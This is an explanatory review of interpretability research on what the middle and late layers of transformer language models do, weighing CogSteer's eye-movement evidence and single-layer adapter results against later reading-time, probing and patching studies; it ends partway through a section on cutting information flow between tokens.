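# What the middle and late layers of transformer language models do, and where steering works

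## Layers, tokens and the claim about their roles

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It passes the text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, which share one design but have different learned weights. Researchers have long asked whether layers at different depths do different things, for instance whether the model processes grammar before meaning, or whether some layers specialise in facts. This matters in practice because anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by altering a single layer has to choose which one to alter.

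A common view is that middle layers integrate information across the words of a text and late layers reason and recall facts, so the middle is the best place to steer a model's meaning. To judge this view, we need to know fairly precisely what a layer is and what kind of evidence can show that layers at a given depth have a particular role.

### One prompt through the stack

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama are decoder-only transformers, which means that the computation at each position in the text can use that position and earlier ones, but not later ones. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If each of the five words in the prompt "The capital of France is" is one token, the model looks up five vectors in its embedding matrix, one per token, and passes them to the first layer.

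*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in terms that much later work has adopted. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes that vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. A hidden state is the value of the vector at one position after a given layer.

A layer has two parts, and both of them add to the stream. The attention part brings in material from earlier positions. The feed-forward part (or MLP) then transforms each position separately. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the update that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out comes to this:

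$$a_{\ell,t} = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \ldots, h_{\ell-1,t})$$

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t})$$

The attention part has several heads that run in parallel. At "is", a head computes a match score between "is" and each of the five positions and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each of the five hidden states by a learned matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. If most of the weight falls on "France", the head adds information about France to the residual stream at "is". Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head copies from is separate from what it copies, and different matrices determine the two.

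The feed-forward part multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. One can treat the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors. Each detector that responds adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the response. This is much like looking up an entry in a table, which is one reason to search the feed-forward parts for stored facts. Ferrando and colleagues trace the comparison with a key-value memory to work from 2021.

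In the two equations, only the attention term has inputs from positions other than $t$. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that the feed-forward part processes each position independently, so information moves between positions only through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the limit with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. The most it can learn is which word tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Given the example prompt, it would guess what usually comes after "is", with no access to "France". For the model to answer "Paris", attention in at least one layer has to carry something from "France" to "is". An experimenter can therefore look for the layers where this "integration across tokens" happens, or block it.

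After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state at "is" by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where LN is the layer normalisation left out above. Because every part of every layer only adds to the stream, the final state is a sum, and (with the normalisation held fixed) so is the score for "Paris": a little from this head, a little from that feed-forward part. Each term also depends on what earlier layers wrote. So a single layer that "does" the capital of France is something an experiment would have to find. The architecture does not guarantee that one exists.

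### The claim, and summaries that contradict it

Steering a model means changing its behaviour by intervening on its internal state. One way is to add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the hidden states while the model runs. Another is to insert a small module, called an adapter, at some layer and train only the adapter.

*CogSteer* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes all three parts of the claim. It assigns the middle layers "further token processing, information integration, and preliminary reasoning", and recommends intervening there. It says late layers "focus more on reasoning and factual knowledge, involving less token processing", and are less suited to semantic steering. It also argues from the architecture that a change made in the middle layers can develop gradually through the layers that follow, instead of forcing an abrupt change in the final prediction.

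*CogSteer* bases its account of what the layers do on a comparison of hidden states with the eye movements of human readers, but this evidence covers only part of the claim. According to the paper's limitations section, the reasoning part rests on one reading task, and Wang and colleagues plan to look for further eye-movement studies for factual knowledge. They also assumed the division into three groups from the start, taking it from earlier interpretability work to make their curves easier to interpret. Even in this account, the middle layers already do some reasoning, so their role overlaps with that of the late layers.

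Other summaries assign these roles differently. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) places the storage and recall of facts at the opposite end of the stack, in the shallow layers, along with local syntax. It describes the intermediate layers as the core of reasoning and the deep layers as refining the output and settling the final answer. The survey is not entirely consistent, since it also describes the intermediate layers as crucial for storing knowledge and cites pruning studies in which the deepest layers contribute rather little.

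Older research on BERT gives a third picture. BERT is an encoder, a transformer in which each position can use the words on both sides, so its results may not carry over to GPT-style models. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies and found wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers, but much less agreement about semantic information. One group of researchers concluded that semantic information is spread across the entire model. Another placed semantic features in the higher layers, although performance peaked at the last layer on only one of its four semantic tasks. On the other three, performance peaked around the middle and then got considerably worse.

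### What counts as the middle

Models differ in their number of layers, so the same layer number can be at different relative depths in different models. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. For example, layer 23 is at 72% depth in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, but at 64% in GPT-2 Large, which has 36.

Wang and colleagues divide a model's layers into early, middle and late thirds, which they call premature, middle and mature. In a model of N layers, the middle third runs from layer N/3 to layer 2N/3, which is layers 11 to 21 in Llama2-7B and layers 12 to 24 in GPT-2 Large. Layer 23 is therefore a middle layer in GPT-2 Large but a late one in Llama2-7B.

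Many authors use "middle" more loosely. The successful reconstructions of sentence structure that Rogers and colleagues file under the middle layers used layers 6 to 9 in the 12-layer BERT and 14 to 19 in the 24-layer version. Those ranges reach 75% and 79% depth, well into the late third. Two papers can report the same layers and seem to disagree, or use the same word about different ones. (Some code also numbers layers from 0, which shifts everything by one.)

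### Readable, computed, effective

A harder problem is that "layer 20 handles facts" can mean any of three things, which researchers test with different tools. It may mean that a researcher can read the fact from the hidden states at layer 20, that layer 20 computes the fact, which was absent from the residual stream before, or that changing the hidden state at layer 20 changes the output.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state, as though the model skipped its remaining layers, and shows which tokens would score highest. It can miss much of the information in that state. On the prompt shown in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a trained correction for each layer gave interpretable results earlier. Training fits the unembedding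 to the last layer, so nonsense at layer 10 may only mean that layer 10 uses a different format.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a model's hidden states. High accuracy on held-out examples shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also learn the task on its own. For example, a probe trained to name capitals could succeed on the raw embedding of "France" by memorising which city goes with which country, with no contribution from the model's layers.

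Ablation removes part of a model (a layer, a head, or a direction in the residual stream) and measures what the model can no longer do. The experimenter may set the component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, and that later components sometimes compensate for the missing one, an effect called self-repair. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the component did nothing.

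Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save a hidden state, and insert it at the same layer and token position while the model runs on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the saved state contained information that determines the answer.

In a hypothetical 32-layer model (the layer numbers are invented), the feed-forward part of layer 8 adds a vector for Paris at the position of "France". Attention in layer 17 copies that vector to the position of "is". Later layers convert it into a form that the unembedding maps to "Paris", and the logit lens at "is" first ranks "Paris" top at layer 24. Replacing the hidden state at "France" with the one at "Italy" from the matching prompt changes the answer to "Rome" at every layer up to 16. From layer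 17 on, the patch has no effect because attention has already copied the Paris vector. The patch works even at layer 3, before the model has retrieved any capital, because it swaps the country and layer 8 then retrieves Rome.

The model computes the fact at layer 8, changing it at "France" has an effect only up to layer 16, and it becomes readable in the output vocabulary at layer 24. All three answers are correct. Token position matters as much as depth, because the same patch applied at "is" would start to work at exactly the layer where it stops working at "France". Some of the disagreement over whether facts are in early or late layers could come from mixing such measurements.

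The residual stream makes this kind of mismatch likely. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists until a later layer deletes it, so a probe at layer 20 may be picking up what layer 5 wrote.

Real models show the same gaps. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether models can tell who is to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where the nearest noun is the wrong answer. It measured the same binary choice with a probe, with the logit lens, and by the model's own answers. The widest gap appeared in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. The probe scored 90%, the logit lens 67%, and the model's answers 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose correctly only 58% of the time on a paraphrase version of the task, while a probe scored 100%.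 In instruction-tuned models, the layer identified with the logit lens came about ten layers after the one identified with the probe. The benchmark has only 48 items, and Lu and colleagues describe the patching behind that last result as preliminary, so the figure of ten is rough. But an offset of about that size is enough to move a finding from one third of a typical model to the next.

For steering, the most important distinction is between where information can be read from the model and where an intervention changes its behaviour. In a test reported in *COMPASS* (2026), researchers chose which attention heads to intervene on only by how well the heads' outputs separated correct from incorrect solutions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the experimenters steered at a single layer, chosen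 because probes worked about as well there as anywhere, and the model's behaviour did not change. Probes at later layers showed that the steering had affected the target layer but that the effect faded within a few layers, which the paper attributes to self-repair. Steering across a range of layers did change the output.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out why a direction that a probe finds can fail as a steering direction. Suppose someone adds a small vector $v$ to a hidden state. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change there into a change in the final token scores, let $r$ mark the vocabulary tokens that express the target concept, and let $p$ be the model's current output probabilities. To a first approximation, the probability of the concept's tokens changes by

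$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. The first factor, capacity, is large if the remaining layers pass the change on to the output at all. Responsiveness, the second, is large if the concept's words already have some probability in this context without dominating it. Alignment, the last, is positive if the push favours those words over unrelated ones. A probe's accuracy guarantees none of them.

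Shafran and Geva tested this on four models with 50 concepts, at layers from about 20% to 95% of the way through each model. Low capacity cut the steering effect by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Poor alignment could reverse the effect, so that a direction associated with a concept suppressed that concept. The output was sensitive to a median of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions in the residual stream, with fewer in early layers and more in late ones. When they confined their probes to the sensitive directions, median steering performance rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. The sensitive directions also changed with context, so even a well-chosen vector at a well-chosen layer can work on one prompt and have little effect on another.

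## Comparing layers with human eye movements, then training one layer at a time

*CogSteer* uses what can be read from a layer to decide where to change the model, although the layer that is easiest to read may not be the best one to change. Wang and colleagues recommend placing a single trained adapter in the middle third of the layers because the correlation between hidden states and the time people spend looking at words peaks there. They then train adapters and measure what happens. The adapter results are stronger evidence than the correlation, and they fit the theory less neatly than the paper suggests.

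### How long a reader looks at a word

A reader's eyes cross a line of text in jumps and rest between the jumps. Each rest is a fixation, and a jump back to earlier text is a regression. Wang and colleagues use five durations that psychologists compute from eye-tracking recordings, each of them a single number per word:

- *First fixation duration* is the length of the first fixation on the word, whether or not more follow.
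- *Single fixation duration* is the same quantity for words that the reader fixated only once.
- *Gaze duration* adds up all fixations from the moment the eyes land on the word until they first leave it.
- *Go-past time* runs from the first landing until the eyes move on to the right, including any regressions in between.
- *Total reading time* adds up every fixation on the word, including those on later visits.

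In an invented example, a reader looks at "treaty" for 200 milliseconds, shifts within the word for another 80, jumps back to an earlier word for 150, returns to "treaty" for 120 and moves on. At the end of the sentence she looks at "treaty" again for 100. The first fixation duration is 200 milliseconds, the gaze duration 280, the go-past time 550 and the total reading time 500. There is no single fixation duration, because she fixated on the word twice before leaving it. Wang and colleagues say their go-past times leave out re-fixations, so their figure would be lower. Psychologists usually take the shorter measures as signs of how hard a word is to recognise. Go-past and total time also reflect difficulty with the surrounding sentence.

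The recordings come from three public collections. In Provo, 84 native English speakers read 55 short passages. The original version of GECO, a Ghent corpus, has 14 English speakers reading a whole Agatha Christie novel. ZuCo 2.0 covers both ordinary reading and a task in which people decided whether a sentence stated a particular relation, such as a person's spouse, employer or nationality.

### One number per layer

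For each word, every layer of Llama2-7B produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and a correlation with reading time needs just one. Wang and colleagues get it by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Each word's position along that direction becomes its score. Write $c_{\ell,i}$ for the score of word $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $e_i^{(k)}$ for eye-movement measure $k$ on the same word. The correlation, taken over all words in the dataset, is

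$$\rho_{\ell,k} = \frac{\sum_i (c_{\ell,i}-\bar c_\ell)\,(e_i^{(k)}-\bar e^{(k)})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_{\ell,i}-\bar c_\ell)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^{(k)}-\bar e^{(k)})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. Repeating this at every layer gives one curve per measure.

Wang and colleagues drew these curves for GPT-2 in three sizes (12, 24 and 36 layers) and for Llama2-7B. In GPT-2, the correlation rises, dips and starts to rise again within the early third of the layers. It peaks in the middle third, then declines before a secondary peak in the late third. All five measures show much the same shape. Llama2-7B differs slightly. Its first layer already correlates with gaze, and its curve hardly declines between the two peaks. The researchers interpret the early rise as initial processing of syntax and meaning, the middle peak as the integration of linguistic information, and the late peak as a final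 integration before the model predicts the next word.

Reducing each layer to one component makes these curves hard to interpret. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance without using the reading times. If a layer stores something closely related to reading difficulty in a direction that accounts for 5% of the variance, the score misses it. The main direction can also differ between layers. It might separate punctuation from words at layer 5, and rare words from common ones at layer 15. A rising curve could mean that deeper layers hold more information about reading difficulty, or only that the same information has moved into the main direction.

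Wang and colleagues took the hidden states only from the feed-forward parts of the layers, because they consider these more important for token prediction, and left the attention parts for future work. But only attention moves information between positions, so a claim about where words get integrated needs evidence about attention. *Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had correlated both attention and feed-forward values with eye-tracking measures.

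### From relation detection to reasoning and facts

The claim that late layers take part in reasoning rests on a comparison of ordinary reading and task reading in ZuCo 2.0. In GPT-2, the correlation is lower in the early third of the layers during task reading than during ordinary reading, but it peaks higher in the middle and then declines less steeply. In Llama2-7B, it is higher during task reading in all three thirds. The task is to detect a relation, which takes some reasoning, so Wang and colleagues infer that the layers with a higher correlation during task reading take part in reasoning.

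By that argument, the middle third of GPT-2 and all of Llama2-7B reason at least as much as GPT-2's late third. A deeper problem is that the people had different tasks in the two conditions, while the model, as far as the analysis defines it, did not. It processed the words of the sentences without being asked to find a relation. A person searching a sentence for a spouse or an employer probably spends more time on names and job titles. If those words also stand out in the hidden states, the correlation rises without any change in what the model does.

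For facts, Wang and colleagues admit that they still lack eye-movement data, and they introduce the idea in the appendix with "we hypothesize". But when they later explain why adapters in late layers work less well, they treat the idea as something their behavioural analysis had established.

### Word length, word frequency and untrained models

People look longer at long words and rare words in almost any context. Hidden states also carry much information about which word the model is processing, and therefore about its length and frequency. The correlation in *CogSteer* does not control for word length or frequency.

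This alone could produce a peak. If two quantities are related only because both depend linearly on word length, their correlation is the product of their correlations with length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gaze duration correlates with length at 0.5, and the main component of the hidden states correlates with length at 0.4 in layer 5 and 0.8 in layer 15. The component would then correlate with gaze duration at 0.20 in layer 5 and 0.40 in layer 15. The correlation would rise towards the middle of the model even if the model did not integrate meaning at all.

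An untrained model is another useful control. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, took hidden states from the Pythia models at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% depth, before and after training. They used every number in the hidden state as a predictor of reading times or brain activity. Vectors from the untrained models also predicted the human data, and on most datasets their predictions improved with model size, because larger models have longer vectors and so give the regression more predictors. The advantage of trained over untrained models shrank with size, and on most datasets it reached zero at a few billion parameters, whichever depth the vectors came from.

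*CogSteer* uses one component instead of thousands of predictors, so the effect of vector length does not carry over directly. The result still needs a comparison with an untrained network, because a network with random weights also gives different words different vectors and could show some correlation with gaze. Wang and colleagues do not make that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the curve comes from what the model learned.

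### Reading times and layers in later work

Later studies add the missing controls, and most find the best match with gaze in earlier layers than *CogSteer* does. Several use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a word given the words before it. Unexpected words have high surprisal, and people tend to read them slowly.

Researchers usually take surprisal from the model's final output. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, took it from every layer of 21 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models by using the logit lens, and repeated the analysis with the tuned lens, the version with a trained correction, on 14 of them. They then fitted the regression

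$$\text{time}(w_t) \sim \sum_{j=0}^{2}\big[\,s_\ell(w_{t-j}) + \text{length}(w_{t-j}) + \text{freq}(w_{t-j})\,\big]$$

where $s_\ell$ is the surprisal at layer $\ell$. The two preceding words are there because a difficult word often slows the reader down on the next one. Kuribayashi and colleagues fitted the regression with and without the surprisal of the current word, and recorded how much the log-likelihood improved. Length and frequency are in both versions, so a layer gets no credit for encoding them.

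The table gives the improvement, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over models, for some of the logit-lens results. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word. In the maze task, they choose between two possible next words, which takes longer and requires them to use the context more.

| Text and human measure | 0–20% depth | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
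| Dundee newspaper articles, gaze duration | 16.49 | 17.75 | 17.41 | 15.13 | 10.44 |
| ZuCo sentences, gaze duration | 34.84 | 35.39 | 31.97 | 23.08 | 9.75 |
| UCL sentences, gaze duration | 22.62 | 26.24 | 25.12 | 15.55 | 5.02 |
| Filler sentences from an older experiment, gaze duration | 8.93 | 8.07 | 8.44 | 8.98 | 12.01 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
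| Natural Stories, maze task | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |

For gaze duration, three of the four texts have a shallow peak between 20% and 40% depth, spanning the early and middle thirds, and then a steep fall. With the tuned lens, the peak for Dundee and ZuCo moves into the first fifth of the model. The filler sentences show the opposite trend, which Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest may be related to their complexity.

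The two rows for Natural Stories are the most informative because they share the same text and models. When the human task changes, the best layers move from the first half of the model to the last fifth. So the layer that best matches human reading depends on which aspect of reading researchers measure. The N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, also tended to fit later layers, though not in every dataset. When Kuribayashi and colleagues tried further measures, such as the time readers spend on a word on a second pass, the link between slow responses and late layers no longer held.

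They attribute this to deeper layers using more context. Surprisal from early layers resembles that of a bigram model, which uses only the preceding word, while surprisal from late layers resembles that of OPT-66B, the best predictor they tested. People who read quickly may also rely on limited context, which would explain why their gaze times match the predictions from earlier layers. This fits the idea that models integrate information gradually with depth, but it doesn't support a special integrating stage in the middle.

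A closer counterpart to *CogSteer* is *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), in which Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues trained a regression at every layer to predict reading times from the full hidden state and standard control variables. They tested it on held-out text. Their main model was mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers. Like Wang and colleagues, they also ran GPT-2 Small and used Provo, which was one of their two datasets.

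Their curve is close to the reverse of *CogSteer*'s. Predictions were best from layers 1 to 10, got worse in the intermediate layers and recovered at the last layer. On Provo, layer 2 best predicted first fixation duration, gaze duration and total reading time. For first fixation duration, hidden states from layer 2 cut the squared error by 17.9 relative to the controls, against 2.3 for ordinary surprisal. Surprisal did better for total reading time, cutting the squared error by 291, against 198 for layer 2. There were exceptions in other languages, such as Greek, where the last layer best predicted gaze duration and total reading time.

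The two papers differ mostly in how much of the hidden state they use. A regression can use any direction, while *CogSteer* keeps only the first principal component. Their results may differ because early layers hold the most usable information about reading times, but spread over directions that the first principal component misses. However, part of Tsipidi and colleagues' curve reflects how easily a regression handles each layer's vectors, whatever the target. When they shuffled the reading times in the training data, errors went up, yet the trend across layers kept some of its shape. When they instead used logit-lens surprisal from the same mGPT layers, the last layers usually did best, so changing the predictor can reverse the trend even with the same model, text and readers.

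Newer models do not restore a clear middle peak either. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, applied the logit lens to 12 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with eye-tracking data from people reading English as a second language. They summarised each curve by its centre of mass, an average of the layer numbers weighted by how much surprisal at each layer improved the fit:

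$$PD = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k\,\Delta LL_k}{N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Delta LL_k}$$

The centre was between 49% and 67% depth for gaze duration and between 54% and 68% for total reading time. These centres are weak evidence that the middle layers do best, because a completely flat curve in a 32-layer model would have its centre at 52%. The curves also varied a lot. Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 13B had several peaks, and the largest Qwen and Llama models did better towards the deeper end. More consistently, total reading time had a deeper centre than gaze duration in all 12 models for readers with large vocabularies, and in 10 of 12 for readers with small ones.

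The practical value is small. Hayakawa and Saggion chose the best internal layer on 11 texts and tested it on a twelfth. It beat the final layer in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the largest drop in prediction error was about 3% compared with using only word length and frequency. They warn against matching layers to stages of human cognition or assuming that layers at the same relative depth do the same thing in different models.

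Depth may also vary from word to word within a model. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, used the tuned lens to follow each word's surprisal through the stack and measured where most of the change took place. If $s_i$ is the surprisal after layer $i$ of $L$, their resolution depth is

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{i-1/2}{L}\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}$$

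In a toy model with four layers, a word whose surprisal goes 10, 4, 3, 3, 2 has a resolution depth of 0.25. A word that goes 10, 9, 9, 3, 2 ends at the same surprisal but has a depth of 0.59.

Across ten models and about 82,000 words in eight collections, people read words with a higher resolution depth slightly more slowly than equally surprising words with a lower one. The effect disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers, and networks with random weights did not show it. It is very small, about 2% of the improvement that surprisal brings, and it depends on one collection for GPT-2 and another for Pythia. In GPT-2 XL, the most common late-resolving words of middling surprisal included "and", "in", "a" and "to". Riccio and Maturo think late resolution marks words that the nearby context leaves open and the wider context settles, which has more to do with sentence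 structure than with factual knowledge.

Brain recordings seem to support the middle layers more than eye movements do, since alignment peaks at intermediate layers in all three models tested in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026). For eye movements, the controlled studies support little of *CogSteer*'s account except that the final layer is often a poor match. The case for intervening in the middle layers therefore has to rest on the results of intervening there.

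### Training an adapter at each layer

Wang and colleagues first tried to make models more toxic. They inserted an adapter at one layer and trained only the adapter, on 13,764 toxic comments. Then they generated 25 short continuations for each of 2,122 prompts and scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automatic scoring service. They took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these over all prompts. They repeated this for every layer of GPT-2 Large, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and compared the results with training adapters in all layers at once.

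The reverse task, detoxification, involves no training of the model that it corrects. It needs a second copy, which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned to be toxic. Both copies process the same text. In the attention part of the chosen layer $M$, each copy has value vectors, which hold the content that attention collects from earlier tokens. Let $v_o$ be such a vector in the original model and $v_c$ the matching one in the toxic copy. The method computes the difference and pushes the original vector the other way:

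$$\Delta v = v_c - v_o, \qquad v' = v_o - (1 + \lVert \Delta v\rVert)^{\alpha}\,\Delta v$$

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.4$, which multiplies a difference of length 3 by $4^{0.4}$, or about 1.74. A last step rescales $v'$ to the length of $v_o$, so that the two differ only in direction. They report a detoxification margin, which compares a layer's toxicity score in the first task with its score after this correction.

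| Model and task | Best layer in the middle third | Compared with the last layer | Compared with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, more toxic | 23 of 36 (64%) | 4.5% better | 0.9% better |
| Llama2-7B, more toxic | 13 of 32 (41%) | 2.8% better | 2.8% better |
| Mistral-7B, more toxic | 13 of 32 (41%) | 11.4% better | 0.01 worse |
| GPT-2 Large, less toxic | 23 of 36 (64%) | 2.9% better | – |
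| Llama2-7B, less toxic | 16 of 32 (50%) | 24% better | – |
| Mistral-7B, less toxic | 15 of 32 (47%) | worse | – |

A single adapter in the middle made these models about as toxic as adapters in every layer did. This is useful because the single adapter needed only about 3% of the trainable parameters and cut Llama2-7B's training time from 205 to 85 minutes. The evidence that one layer does *better* than all of them is weaker. In both GPT-2 Large and Llama2-7B, one layer scores 0.87 and all layers score 0.86. For Llama2-7B, these rounded scores allow a relative gain of at most 2.3%, slightly below the reported 2.8%. The gaps are so small that repeating the training could easily change which layer scores highest.

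GPT-2 Large also has effective layers well outside the middle. Adapters at layers 1 to 4 and 6 to 8, more than half of the early third, all beat the all-layer baseline. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is due to the type of adapter. GPT-2 got a standard adapter that acts directly on the hidden states. Llama2-7B, whose early layers did not stand out, got one that modifies attention. Mistral-7B could help test this explanation because it got the same type of adapter as GPT-2, but in discussing Mistral, they compare layer 13 only with the last layer and the full set.

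A simpler explanation accounts for a good part of these results without giving the middle layers any special role in meaning. An adapter at the last layer can change the prediction at each position, but no later layer can build on the change or carry it to other tokens through attention. An adapter at layer 2 or layer 15 is followed by many layers that can do both. This would explain why the last layer is a bad choice for toxicity and why GPT-2's early layers are a good one. Based on the eye-movement curves, we would have expected a different result, because they have a secondary peak in the late third, where adapters did nothing remarkable in either GPT-2 Large or Llama2-7B.

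Detoxification in Mistral-7B is a more awkward exception. Layers 23 and 32 had higher margins than layer 15, by 0.14 on average. Layer 23 is in the late third, and layer 32 is the last layer, which the paper argues against using. Wang and colleagues still prefer the middle because its scores are more stable from layer to layer. They suggest that Mistral's late layers respond well because the model was trained for safety and human values. But they say Llama2-7B had such training too, and its last layer did far worse than the middle.

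The margin is a questionable measure because it depends on how much toxicity the first task produced. A layer that is easy to make toxic has more toxicity to remove, so training it can give a high margin without making the final model less toxic. Wang and colleagues explain the high margins in GPT-2's early layers this way. Final toxicity scores, where lower is better, are less favorable to single-layer training in GPT-2 Large, at 0.63 for one layer and 0.60 for all layers. Llama2-7B does better with one layer (0.59 against 0.62), and Mistral-7B scores 0.68 both ways.

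### Language understanding, and a check on the average

In their third set of experiments, Wang and colleagues compared a single adapter at the best middle layer with adapters in all layers. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, which cover sentiment, paraphrase, and inference from one sentence to another. The best layer was usually 19 in GPT-2 Large (53% depth), 14 in Llama2-7B (44%) and 12 in Mistral-7B (38%), though it shifted slightly for individual tasks. The largest shift was in Llama2-7B, where layer 19 worked best on WNLI, a small task about resolving pronouns.

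On the test sets, Llama2-7B averaged 80.5 across eight tasks after training one layer and 78.7 after training all of them. Much of the gap comes from RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where training one layer scored 74.7 and training all layers scored 58.2. Over the other seven tasks, training all layers averaged slightly higher, at 81.6 compared with 81.4 for one layer.

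| Model | One layer, 8 tasks | All layers, 8 tasks | One layer, without RTE | All layers, without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 75.8 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 80.5 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.2 | 77.3 | 83.6 | 80.8 |

Llama2-7B's other large gain from training a single layer was on WNLI, where the 8.9-point lead amounts to 13 of only 146 test examples. With both RTE and WNLI excluded, training all layers scores higher, 86.0 to 84.2. Training a single layer keeps a real advantage in Mistral-7B even without RTE, but it never had one in GPT-2 Large. On both versions of MNLI, another inference task, training all layers scored higher in all three models.

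RTE has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50%. With adapters in all layers, Llama2-7B reached 58.2 and Mistral-7B 52.3. Scores like these suggest that the all-layer training went wrong on this task, perhaps through overfitting or an unsuitable learning rate. A single adapter has far fewer parameters and may just be harder to ruin. In that case one adapter in an early layer might have done as well, and the GLUE experiments cannot rule this out because of how Wang and colleagues chose the layer. For a model with $N$ layers, their rule is

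$$M' = \underset{N/3\,\le\,\ell\,\le\,2N/3}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{Score}(\ell)$$

with the score measured on validation data. The search never leaves the middle third. Wang and colleagues report that the best layer "consistently falls within the middle bucket" and take this as agreement with the eye-movement analysis, but the rule allows no other outcome. The toxicity experiments did cover every layer, and those are the ones that turned up GPT-2's effective early layers and Mistral's effective late ones.

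## Cutting the flow of information between tokens at different depths

*CogSteer*'s eye-movement analysis left out attention, so it could not show where information flows between tokens. A more direct way to find the layers that integrate a text is to cut this flow at a chosen depth and check whether the model still answers correctly. If integration happens in the middle third of the layers, cutting the flow in later layers should reduce accuracy only slightly.

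Such a cut can interfere with two processes. One is the answer position reading from earlier positions, and the other is each layer updating the hidden states at those earlier positions. Because of these updates, the hidden state at "Italy" can hold more information at layer 15 than at layer 5. The updates may stop mattering halfway through the layers, even if the answer position still reads from earlier positions much later. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from treating reading and updating as the same thing.

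### Replacing, freezing and swapping earlier tokens

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, altered the hidden states of every token except the current one, without retraining the model. They used three general models with 32 layers each (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) and a mathematical model, Llemma-7B. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of Italy?", they chose a layer $k$ and did one of four things:

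- *Noise.* They overwrote the hidden state at every earlier position with a vector of the same length but no usable content, either random numbers or the original numbers in shuffled order. The layers above $k$ then ran as usual. If the model still answers "Rome", the current position had already collected what it needed.
- *Freezing.* They set $h_{\ell,i} = h_{k,i}$ for every layer $\ell > k$ and every earlier position $i$. Later layers can still read these states, but the states stop developing.
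- *Swapping.* They patched only the state at "Italy", using the state at "France" from the same layer of another prompt.
- *Skipping attention.* From layer $k$ upward, they ran only the feed-forward parts.

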